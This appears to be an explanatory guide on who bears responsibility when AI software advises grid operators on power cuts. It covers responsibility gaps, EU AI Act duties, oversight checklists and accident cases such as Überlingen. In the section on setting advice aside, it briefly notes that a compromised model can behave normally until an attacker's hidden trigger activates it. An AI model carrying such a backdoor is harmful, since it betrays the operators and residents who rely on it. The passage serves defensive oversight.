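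Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. The operators also could detect the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. The case suggests that a company should publish the facts it has in the first days after an accident and wait before naming a culprit.

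Elish chose famous accidents, so her work can't show how often moral crumple zones occur. She also doesn't claim that the operators in those accidents made no mistakes. Still, an AI adviser seems more likely than a fully automatic system to create a moral crumple zone, because the adviser records a person's approval for every action.

### Whether someone is always responsible

Many critics of the responsibility gap think designers and managers are responsible because they chose to accept the risk. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, argues that there is no gap when people knowingly deploy a weapon that will commit war crimes, and that a gap is most plausible when they didn't know the weapon could do so. By this test, the February death leaves no culpability gap. The operations manager knew the records were late and had already caused one wrong recommendation. He didn't foresee this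 particular man's death, but he had every reason to foresee harm of that kind.

This answer works less well when a company has tested its software carefully and nobody knew about the fault. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame in such a case but see nothing new in it. They compare it to a bridge collapse that is nobody's fault, which society tolerates if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who discuss this view, reply that it is still unclear whether standards of reasonable care can be set for AI as they are for bridges, so Simpson and Müller are assuming what they have to prove. That seems right, though a company can reduce the problem by writing down which tests and checks it considers reasonable before it uses the software.

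Daniel Tigard goes further, arguing, as Danaher reports in the article discussed below, that if nobody is a fitting target for blame, the demand for someone to blame is mistaken and nothing is missing. According to Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, the debate still depends on an older question, how much "reactive attitudes" such as resentment matter to responsibility. An explanation and a repair may be enough if blame is mainly a way to improve behaviour, but if resentment is a proper response to a wrong, having no one to resent is a real loss.

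### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues that people should sometimes welcome them. In a tragic choice, moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. People may tell themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, leave it to someone else, or make it themselves. Whoever makes it may suffer lasting guilt and unfair blame. Leaving the choice to a machine, which doesn't suffer, could spare everyone that burden, but only if people don't then trace responsibility back to a human.

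Ezio Di Nucci objects that people can't give away responsibility like this. He thinks hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when the choice itself would not have been, as when two farmers ask an arbitrator to divide a field. He also doubts that anyone should be blamed for a tragic choice. Another objection is that organisations could use a complicated machine to hide their own part in a harm. Danaher answers that, before delegating, they should openly discuss whether the choice is really tragic and whether the machine is reliable.

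An adviser can't provide the relief Danaher describes, because the operator still has to approve the cut and live with it. The February death wasn't tragic in his sense, since starting with North would have met every obligation. But on some evenings both areas might have a patient whose battery is about to fail. Danaher's view is persuasive in those cases, and an operator who follows the approved rule shouldn't bear the blame for a death. The written rule gives her that protection without any machine, and the people who approved it can explain it. Danaher also suggests that an opaque system might sometimes be better because it hides the trade-off, but a company that has to justify its power cuts to residents can hardly accept that.

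### An experiment with drones

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people still feel responsible when software narrows their options. The 274 participants, recruited online, each watched ten 40-second videos of an autonomous delivery drone. In each video the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and participants had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all.

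For each group of participants, a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions selectable and greyed out the others as unsafe. It never removed the correct action, but in the tenth flight every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Other statements covered whether they had caused the crash and could have foreseen it.

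| Measure | One selectable action, compared with two, four or six |
|---|---|
| Own responsibility | Lower |
| Developer's responsibility | No significant difference |
| Correct decisions in the first nine flights | More |
| Time taken to decide | Less |

People with only one action also felt they had less knowledge and less causal influence over the crash. The groups with two, four and six actions didn't differ significantly on any measure in the table. The paper is inconsistent about the AI's responsibility. Its abstract reports no difference between groups, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. In all groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

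The only restriction that made the drone measurably safer was therefore the one that made people feel less responsible. Faas and colleagues see a dilemma, because organisations use human oversight partly so that someone can take genuine responsibility. Removing the overseer's choice may defeat that purpose, but keeping it may lead to more crashes. They also warn that designers could exploit the result by adding a useless second option to make people feel responsible.

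But how responsible people feel doesn't always match how responsible they are. Participants with several actions to choose from accepted more responsibility for the tenth crash than those with only one, although nobody could have prevented it. They may also have been thinking of earlier flights, when a bad choice could crash the drone. Participants with one action could hardly cause a crash that way, since their only action was the right one. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the effect of having more actions to choose from. Its participants also risked nothing and probably had little experience with drones.

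Real load-shedding software will sometimes remove the right option, and the operator then can't correct the error. If restricting her choice would still save lives overall, the company should probably do it, and the managers who removed her options should answer for the resulting power cuts. Leaving a worse option on her screen just so that she can take the blame would endanger patients.

### Blame for following and for refusing

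An operator may be blamed whether she follows an automated system or overrides it, and Elish's cases include both. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that had started automatically, because misleading readings suggested there was too much water. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Early headlines blamed human error, and a journalist later said the plant would have saved itself if the operators hadn't intervened.

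In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in automatic braking was disabled while Uber's system was driving. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, but didn't rule out charges against the safety driver, who hadn't braked in time.

Judging operators by results makes this worse. Suppose the operator notices something that suggests a 30 per cent chance that the advice is wrong, and following wrong advice would do four times as much harm as rejecting right advice. If rejecting right advice does one unit of harm, the expected harm is

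following: 0.3 × 4 = 1.2

rejecting: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

She should reject the advice, but the advice will turn out to be right in seven cases out of ten. A company that judges her by results will blame her in those seven cases, although she chose well every time. That gives her one more reason to accept advice she doubts.

The company can reduce the double bind by asking the same questions whether the operator accepted or refused the advice. Did she make the checks she had time for? Did anything she knew contradict the advice? Was a workable alternative ready? If the answers show that she acted reasonably, the company should pay for any damage, because it asked her to use her judgement and benefits when she does. She still has to explain her decision, and she should lose this protection if she skipped a check she had time for or spared an area because a friend lives there.

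### Dividing the duties beforehand

The fictional company could agree on the following duties with its staff, its supplier and the regulator.

| | Duty to prevent harm | Duty to explain | Blame is fair if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Read the log at the start of the shift, make the agreed checks, and refuse advice that conflicts with known facts | What she saw and why she agreed or refused | She skipped a check she had time for or ignored a fact she knew |
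| Duty manager | Pass on local faults, and suspend the advice if its data is unreliable | What he told the shift, and when | He failed to pass on something he knew the operator needed |
| Company | Repair known faults or stop using the advice, and test whether the checks fit the time | Why it uses this software, and what went wrong | Its managers knew of a danger, or should have known, and left it |
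| Supplier | Disclose delays and other limits, and show the age of the data on screen | How the software produced the recommendation | It hid a limit, or assumed without asking that operators knew of it |
| Regulator | Ask for evidence that the data is good enough for the rule | Why it approved the rule | It approved the rule without the evidence it was supposed to obtain |

These assignments are fair only if each person has the power to carry out the duties listed in the table. The duty manager can't suspend the advice if only the operations manager has the password. The operator can't read the log if she has to answer calls as soon as her shift starts, so the company should give her ten minutes to read it.

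It also needs a deadline for repairs. For example, if a fault could endanger a patient, the software must stop recommending areas after seven days unless a named manager signs an extension and gives a reason. In January, the operations manager could postpone the repair by doing nothing, but a deadline would have required him to sign for the delay and explain it.

The supplier's contract should require it to open its records to investigators. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention private contractors in the United States who could not or would not explain why their welfare software had made mistakes. Gevaert and colleagues ask whether the developer of an algorithm or the organisation using it should have to account for it. After a power cut, the power company should have to answer to residents, since they never chose the supplier and may not know its name. The company can then demand answers from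 the supplier.

Lastly, the parties should agree on how to compensate victims. Danaher suggests social insurance funds, which pay people who were harmed without making an individual liable. The company and its supplier could pay into such a fund every year, so that a family doesn't have to wait for investigators to decide whom to blame. Legal liability is a separate matter, and a payment from the fund shouldn't end the investigation.

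If these duties had been in force in February, the operations manager would deserve the most blame, because he knew about the danger and had weeks to act. The engineer also knew about the delay and could have put a date on the screen. The duty manager's lapse was smaller, but one sentence from him might have saved the man. The official deserves some blame if checking the data was part of the job. The operator probably deserves none, because nobody had told her about the fault and her screen didn't show that anything was missing. That would change if the fault was in the log and she had used her ten minutes for something else.

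Now suppose that the records were up to date, there had been no fault that afternoon, and the ventilator's battery had a defect that no reasonable test would have found. Everyone did their duty, so nobody deserves blame for the man's death, and it would be wrong to pick the operator just because her name is in the log. The company still owes his family an explanation and compensation, and it should ask the manufacturer to examine the other batteries of that type before the next cut.

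## Checking which laws apply

The fictional company has agreed who must prevent harm and who must explain it, but its legal duties may be different. If it operates in the European Union, the main law on its software is the AI Act of 2024, which bans some AI systems and sets its strictest requirements for those it classes as "high-risk". The Act calls the supplier the "provider" and the infrastructure company the "deployer". It also uses "operator" for any business in the supply chain, so when the company's lawyers say "operator", they may not mean the person in the control room.

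The EU changed the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended articles. Older summaries may be out of date, particularly on what counts as high-risk and when the duties begin.

### Safety components and dispatch systems

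Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and two of them matter here:

- Point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.
- Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances, or decides which call they answer first. It also covers emergency patient triage.

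An ambulance service's dispatch software is high-risk under point 5(d) whether or not it is a safety component. Software that recommends where a grid company should send its only mobile generator probably isn't high-risk under that point, because sending a generator is not an emergency first response service. Point 2 does not mention railways or aviation. AI in those sectors can be high-risk as part of a regulated product, but most of the Act's requirements apply to such products only once lawmakers add them to transport law.

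The grid company therefore has to work out whether its software is a safety component. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes two ways to qualify. Software qualifies if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It also qualifies without that intention if a malfunction would endanger health, safety or property.

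The 2026 amendments exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance or performance optimisation. But under the new Article 6(1b), a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, so a supplier can't escape the rules just by calling its load-shedding software an optimiser. The Act also defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's sales material, so a supplier that advertises fewer blackouts will struggle to argue that its product has nothing to do with safety.

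### The Commission's draft guidelines

In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* to help companies and authorities classify systems consistently. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act. National authorities will probably still follow them, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*.

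The draft takes a narrow view of infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that an infrastructure system is high-risk only if it is a safety component, serves one of the sectors in point 2, and is used by a company officially designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a large water company but not at a small one next door, although their customers need water equally.

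The draft also requires a safety component to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly, for example by detecting dangerous conditions, limiting harm or supervising another safety system. These are some of its examples:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to monitor load distribution, stability or shutdown procedures | Forecasting electricity demand, where separate systems handle safety |
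| Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights to match | Analysing traffic flow without directly triggering any change |
| Sensing pressure in a water system | Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline whose safety systems work independently |

The Commission had apparently not adopted the final guidance by 12 November 2026, when Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described it as a draft. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year. The draft came out seven weeks before the EU signed the amendments, so the final version may have to give more weight to the failure route.

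### Classifying the load-shedding software

Suppose the fictional company has critical-entity status. Its software recommends how to take 60 MW off an overloaded line before the region loses power. This seems to count as limiting harm, and it resembles the draft's example of monitoring grid stability.

The line's automatic protection gives the supplier only a weak argument. The gas pipeline has such protection too, but the line's works by disconnecting it, which could cause a blackout across the region. A better argument is that the software only advises, like the tool that analyses traffic flow. However, the anomaly detector also only provides information, and the draft still counts it as high-risk. Legal 500 reports that in employment, the draft considers a system's actual influence, so having a person formally make the final decision doesn't necessarily keep the system out of the high-risk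 class. The same principle should presumably apply to power cuts.

The ranking of North and South is harder to classify. Either cut would protect the grid equally well, so the ranking does nothing for the infrastructure's physical integrity. But a bad ranking can kill someone, as it did in February, which seems to satisfy the failure route. The Act's recital on infrastructure mentions people's health and safety as well as physical integrity. The software is therefore probably high-risk, and the company should treat it as such, though a court could disagree about the ranking.

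Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to be of little use for infrastructure. It is unlikely to cover a system whose recommendation an operator has four minutes to judge. It never applies to an Annex III system that profiles people, which might include software that uses health records to predict whose battery will fail first.

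The company could also become a provider by accident. If it buys a general-purpose language-model assistant and tells operators to ask it which area to cut off, the company may have turned the assistant into a high-risk system. Under Article 25, the company would take on the provider's duties, including testing and technical documentation. The original supplier must normally help, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The company should therefore check the assistant's terms for such an exclusion before it needs the supplier's help.

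New weights could have the same effect. A change that affects compliance and wasn't planned for in the original conformity assessment can count as a substantial modification, and whoever makes it becomes the provider. If the regulator will review the weights every summer, the supplier should include the range of changes those reviews could bring in its assessment.

### What Articles 14 and 26 require

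Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations.

Article 14's requirement about awareness of automation bias is modest. In the flight-simulator experiments described earlier, training about this bias didn't reduce omission errors. A supplier might claim to comply by putting a warning on the screen, although showing the date of the outage records would protect patients better. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for judging a recommendation, so the company can't look up whether four minutes is enough.

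Technical standards may eventually fill in such details, and a provider that follows them can presume that its system complies. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies have so far published only one harmonised standard, on quality management.

Under Article 26, the company must assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell affected workers before it introduces the system.

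The most demanding duty applies when the company has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The company must then inform the supplier and the authority without undue delay and suspend the system. If this duty had applied in January, when the operations manager learned that late records had caused a wrong recommendation, he could not have waited until spring. Even the seven-day repair deadline in the company's own rules would probably be too long.

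### Whether a person must approve every action

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, context and "level of autonomy". Some people read this as a ban on high-risk systems without a human in the loop, but the text doesn't support that, because a ban on autonomous action would make the phrase "level of autonomy" pointless. The article also mentions a stop button, which is more useful to someone watching a system than to someone who approves each step.

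Article 14(5) requires human confirmation before anyone acts on the output only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. At least two people must normally verify the match separately. The legislators could evidently have required prior approval for infrastructure too, but they did not.

A human-on-the-loop system can be lawful if the person watching can intervene effectively. Software that completes a harmful cut before anyone can react would be harder to defend, unless people had set strict limits beforehand and could reverse the cut in time. An Approve button doesn't guarantee compliance if the operator has no time to check the advice.

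### What people who lose power can ask for

Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess how certain high-risk systems will affect people's fundamental rights. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system seriously affects them. Both articles exclude the infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III, but not the dispatch systems in point 5(d).

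| | Load-shedding software (point 2) | Ambulance dispatch software (point 5(d)) |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental-rights assessment before first use | Exempt | Required for public bodies and private providers of public services |
| Explanation to a person seriously affected | No right under Article 86 | Right under Article 86 |
| Complaint to the authority under Article 85 | Available | Available |

If an ambulance comes late because software gave the call a low priority, Article 86 of the AI Act lets the patient ask what part the software played in the decision. The family of the man whose ventilator stopped has no such right under the Act. Proving that the software was a safety component wouldn't help them, because Article 86 exempts safety components of critical infrastructure. If it wasn't one, Article 86 would apply only if another point in Annex III covered it.

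The exemption makes sense for a pressure sensor, which doesn't choose between people, but much less sense for software that recommends which district goes without heating. The legislators may not have had such software in mind when they wrote the exemption.

Article 26(11) might help the family a little. It requires companies to tell people when a high-risk Annex III system helps to make decisions "related to natural persons", and it has no exemption for infrastructure. It is unclear whether this covers a decision to cut off 40,000 people or only decisions about a particular person. Even if it covers the cutoff, the company would only have to tell the people affected that it used the system.

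The company can offer more than the law requires. Article 86 describes a suitable explanation, which covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The company could tell the family in writing that the software recommended starting with South, that its records lacked the afternoon's fault, and that the operator approved the cut without knowing the records were incomplete. It could also voluntarily carry out the Article 27 assessment, listing who might be affected, what could go wrong, who would oversee the system and how people could complain.

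### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties for both infrastructure and dispatch systems apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus attributes the delay partly to late standards. But Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new date is fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards aren't ready.

High-risk systems already in use before that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities, however, must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030, according to McCann FitzGerald. A private grid company could therefore use its 2026 software for years without falling under the high-risk rules. This gives it a reason to put off a redesign that would make the software safer, such as replacing a ranked list with a comparison of consequences.

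Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the 2026 amendments softened this.

### Reporting a serious incident

From December 2027, a company that identifies a serious incident involving a high-risk system must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority. The provider must report it as soon as it establishes a likely causal link, and in any case within these limits, counted from the day the provider or the company becomes aware of the incident:

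| Result of the incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

An incident counts even if the AI system causes the harm indirectly, so human approval doesn't remove the duty to report. The February death would qualify. A four-hour blackout might not qualify as a disruption of infrastructure, because the disruption must be "irreversible" and the company can restore the power. It is unclear, though, what "irreversible" means for a grid. The provider can send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

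The AI Act requires providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws to report only breaches of fundamental-rights duties. This could apply to a grid company that develops its own software. Near misses aren't serious incidents, so the wrong recommendation that an operator caught in January would not require a serious-incident report. It might still trigger the duty to warn the supplier and suspend the system.

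### Claiming damages

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states apply it through national laws to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The family of the man who died could claim damages from the supplier without proving that anyone was careless, but they would have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused his death. A court can order the supplier to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the supplier refuses.

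The supplier owes the family just as much even if the operator approved the cut or the company delayed the repair, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the company afterwards. This partly protects the family from the tendency, discussed in the last section, to put all the blame on the person nearest the machine. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not a factory's lost production.

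A claim against the infrastructure company would usually depend on national law, unless the company had built the software or substantially modified it. The European Commission proposed common EU rules on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Rules and guidance in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act for infrastructure companies. The nearest binding rules are NERC's reliability standards, which become mandatory for the high-voltage grid when the federal regulator FERC approves them. The standards require companies to staff key real-time control positions with certified system operators. They also require companies that run the grid to act to keep it reliable, including by shedding load.

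NERC defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel, not a discussion of possible options. A software recommendation therefore becomes an operating instruction only when a person issues it as one. This assigns authority more clearly than anything in Article 14, but it doesn't ensure that the person has time to judge the advice. NERC's standards don't forbid automation, since they require automatic load shedding when the grid's frequency falls too far. They mostly don't cover the local networks that supply homes.

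In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. It advises companies to keep people responsible for safety decisions, to test AI before connecting it to equipment and to prepare ways of working without it. It applies more directly to the load-shedding problem than most general AI guidance, but it is voluntary. A company can ignore it without breaking the law, though a court or regulator might later ask why the company rejected the advice.

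A Montana law passed in 2025 requires companies that deploy an AI system to control critical infrastructure, wholly or partly, to have a reasonable risk management policy that takes recognised standards into account. Software that needs an operator's approval for every recommendation may not "control" anything in this sense. If it doesn't, the law would apply to the fictional company only once it let the software operate the switches.

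New York has chosen to audit how its utilities use AI. An audit can reveal tools that the regulator didn't know about, but its recommendations are binding only if a law or an order from the regulator makes them so.

### Duties that remain where the law is silent

None of these laws specifies how much a household's four hours without heating should count against a firm's lost production. The AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems and examine their data for bias, but software could pass the tests while valuing those four hours at less than €55. The company still owes residents a public decision on how to weigh these losses, made by people with the authority to decide.

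Critical-entity status is also a poor guide to who can be hurt. A small water company without that status may serve a hospital, and its software may fall outside the high-risk rules. Its managers should still test whether operators can catch the software's wrong advice, because the hospital's patients face the same danger either way.

The hardest case may be old software that the Act does not cover. Suppose a redesign would prevent some wrong cuts but would also bring the system under the Act and add €300,000 in compliance costs. The company may lawfully keep the old version. If it does, its managers should be able to explain to the people in North and South why saving that money was worth the extra risk to them, and they should record their reason before the next winter.

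## Using the advice in an emergency and reviewing it afterwards

The next time a line overloads, the operator will have only minutes to use what the company has prepared. Under the timetable worked out earlier, she has one minute to confirm the data and four to judge the advice.

### Six steps

1. Confirm the data (one minute). She checks that the measurements are current and still changing, and reads the date of the outage records.
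2. Check that the situation lies within the approved domain (half a minute). The software can compare the grid with the configurations engineers have tested. She has to add anything it can't detect, such as a warning about a cyberattack.
3. Compare the advice with one independent indicator (two minutes). This has to come from a source the software doesn't use, such as the logbook or a crew on the phone.
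4. Decide (one minute). She accepts the advice, takes the tested alternative or follows the printed order of areas. If she is still undecided when the minute ends, she takes the option the company has named as the default, because waiting can also black out the region.
5. Say why (half a minute). She speaks one sentence aloud, such as "South first, because every battery there lasts three hours", and a microphone records it.
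6. Watch the result. She checks that the current on the line has fallen and that the right area is off, and stays ready to reverse the cut if someone there is in danger.

In the third step, it is easy to check the wrong fact. Suppose the software recommends North because North has had the fewest hours without power. She needs to check those hours against the logbook, because they put North ahead of South. A second meter on the overloaded line would only confirm the overload, which isn't in doubt.

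Saying the reason aloud takes less time than typing it and lets a colleague object. The operator may also realize that her only reason is the recommendation. But nobody has tested this sequence as a whole, and people can recite a checklist without thinking. The company should time it in drills and replace any check that never catches a planted error.

### When to set the advice aside

Some signs should make the operator stop using the advice altogether:

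- Sensors contradict each other, for example when two meters on the same line differ by more than their normal error.
- Readings have stopped changing, or no alarms arrive on a day when there should be many.
- Someone may have tampered with the data or the software. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a compromised model can appear to work normally until an attacker's trigger activates it, so a good record is no reassurance.
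- The recommendation keeps changing although the grid hasn't, or stays the same although the grid has. Sharma and Pursiainen note that AI in genuinely new conditions may repeat earlier responses or behave erratically.
- The situation has no precedent in the company's tests.

An unstable recommendation can still be a good one. If North and South score almost equally, a tiny change in demand can reverse their order, and either choice may be acceptable. The operator should worry when a tiny change moves the advice from a two-hour cut to one that outlasts people's batteries.

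An operator who sets the software's advice aside loses its help, and an attacker might even want her to distrust software that is working. The company should let her suspend the advice immediately and on her own authority, give her a printed plan to use instead, and require the duty manager to find the cause of the problem before anyone switches the advice back on.

### The collision at Überlingen

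Two aircraft collided over southern Germany on 1 July 2002 after one crew followed automatic advice and the other followed a human controller. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute. A Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at the same altitude. Both had TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft. When two aircraft are at risk of colliding, their devices tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

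| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

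The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS instruction to descend. On the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technical work had disabled his radar's visual collision warning, and he didn't know. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone him, but the lines were down.

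BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The combination of the two sources of advice led to the collision. The Tupolev's manual didn't make clear which took priority, since one passage prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS and another described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The crew had studied TCAS but never practised with it in a simulator.

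### Does a human always need the last word?

Three months after the collision, the investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. International aviation rules now require this unless following the advice would endanger the aircraft. Under European rules, a controller who hears that a pilot is following TCAS must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

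This counts against the view that a human should always have the last word. The captain used his own judgement, and the aircraft would probably have missed each other if he had followed the machine's advice. He couldn't know in 36 seconds what the other crew would do, whereas the two machines had already coordinated their advice. The view also leaves open whether that human should be the captain or the controller.

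People still have considerable authority under the rule. They chose it calmly and in advance, and a pilot may depart from it to avoid a danger such as hitting the ground. Pilots will sometimes have to follow poor advice, but the rule prevents the worse result of two crews making reasonable choices that conflict.

The case for obeying TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, depends on conditions that load-shedding advice mostly lacks. Everyone agrees that the aircraft must not collide, but people disagree about how to weigh cold homes against lost production. Flight crews have no time to check TCAS instructions, while the grid operator usually has a few minutes to check the advice. TCAS also coordinates the two crews' manoeuvres, whereas nobody in North has to act in step with the operator when she cuts power to South.

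A closer parallel is two neighbouring grid companies that both reroute power to protect a shared line. If one follows a joint plan and the other improvises, they may together overload another line. They should agree beforehand whose instructions take priority, and these could be the software's. It therefore seems better to say that people should have the last word on which source to obey, and that they may sometimes have good reason to decide this before the emergency.

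### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout's start to FirstEnergy, a grid company in Ohio. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in the company's control room stalled. The system still collected accurate measurements, but it no longer alerted anyone to problems and had no way to warn operators that the alarm software had failed.

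FirstEnergy's operators assumed that nothing was wrong because they saw no alarms. At 14:32 the neighbouring company AEP phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had seen no alarm and dismissed the report. AEP called again at 15:19 and received much the same answer. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines failed after touching overgrown trees.

Technical staff knew about the computer trouble. They restarted a server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed it, but they didn't ask the control room whether the alarms worked. At 15:42 an operator told them that nothing seemed to be updating. The wider collapse began soon after 16:05. According to the investigators, shedding enough load in time would have kept the blackout within northern Ohio.

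Each phone call from AEP gave the operators information that didn't depend on their faulty screen, but they used the screen to judge the call. A better rule is to treat the screen as suspect until someone has checked the equipment itself. The investigators also wanted lawmakers to protect operators from lawsuits when they shed load under approved guidelines, because fear of being sued could make them hesitate.

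### What can be inferred without AI

The accidents involving TCAS and FirstEnergy's alarm software show what can happen when people have conflicting instructions and no clear order of priority, or when a tool fails silently. An AI adviser can create both situations. But unlike the AI advisers discussed here, these systems didn't learn from data or write explanations, so the accidents can't show how often an AI adviser would be wrong or how persuasive its mistakes would be.

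In both accidents, people did not know that a warning system had stopped working. The BFU recommended that controllers' workstations show when the collision warning is unavailable. The fictional company could send its software a test case with a known answer every minute, and grey out the recommendation if the answer is late or wrong. This would detect a stalled program but not out-of-date outage records, which need a separate check.

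Public investigations of similar depth into AI advice in infrastructure emergencies are hard to find for 2025 and 2026. This doesn't show that the advice is safe, because few control rooms seem to use it in emergencies yet, the AI Act doesn't count near misses as serious incidents, and a full investigation can take almost two years, as the one into Überlingen did. For now, companies will have to learn mainly from their own near misses, and they could help each other by publishing them.

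### What to log

Investigators need to know what the operator could see, which may differ from what was in the database. After Überlingen, BFU recommended equipment that could replay a controller's display completely, including the settings he had selected, and microphones to record background speech at workstations. For each recommendation, the fictional company should keep:

- the input data, with the time of each measurement and the time it arrived
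- the software version, the weights and the options it considered
- the screen as the operator saw it, and what she opened or dismissed
- her spoken reason, her phone calls and the switching that followed
- for a language-model assistant, the exact question and answer, since asking again may produce a different answer

Reviewers need accurate times to establish what people knew and when. An operator's log in FirstEnergy's control room had a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force couldn't establish whether someone wrote it then or added it later. If it was written then, somebody noticed the failure almost immediately but nobody acted on it; otherwise, the failure went unnoticed. The task force also found that companies had never collected some of the data it needed, so parts of the blackout may never be fully explained.

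The AI Act requires companies to keep logs for six months, which is too short for an investigation that takes two years. The fictional company should keep all records connected with an emergency until all reviews and claims have ended. Constant recording is hard on staff, who may stop speaking freely if managers listen to their conversations. The company could delete audio recordings after a month unless there was an incident, and bar managers from using them in appraisals.

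### Reviewing advice that people followed and advice they rejected

Companies naturally investigate accidents and rejected advice, but these are a biased sample of the software's recommendations. Suppose the software gives 200 recommendations in a year and ten are wrong. Operators reject four of the ten and follow the other six, only one of which causes visible harm. A company that reviews only rejections and accidents will find five errors and miss the other five.

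A better review asks a different question in each case:

| | Advice was right | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator followed it | Did she have a reason besides the recommendation? | Could anything within reach have revealed the error? |
| Operator rejected it | What made her doubt it, and was the doubt reasonable? | Which fact revealed the error, and can every operator see it? |

The company can find many of the harmless errors automatically. Once late outage records arrive, the software can repeat all 200 calculations with complete data, and engineers can examine each recommendation that changes. A simulator can estimate whether a rejected recommendation would have protected the line, but it can't show everything that would have happened, so reviewers must be free to answer "unknown".

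Reviewers also know how the emergency ended, which distorts their judgement. Because of hindsight bias, they tend to think people should have seen the outcome coming, and because of outcome bias, they tend to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person could have known.

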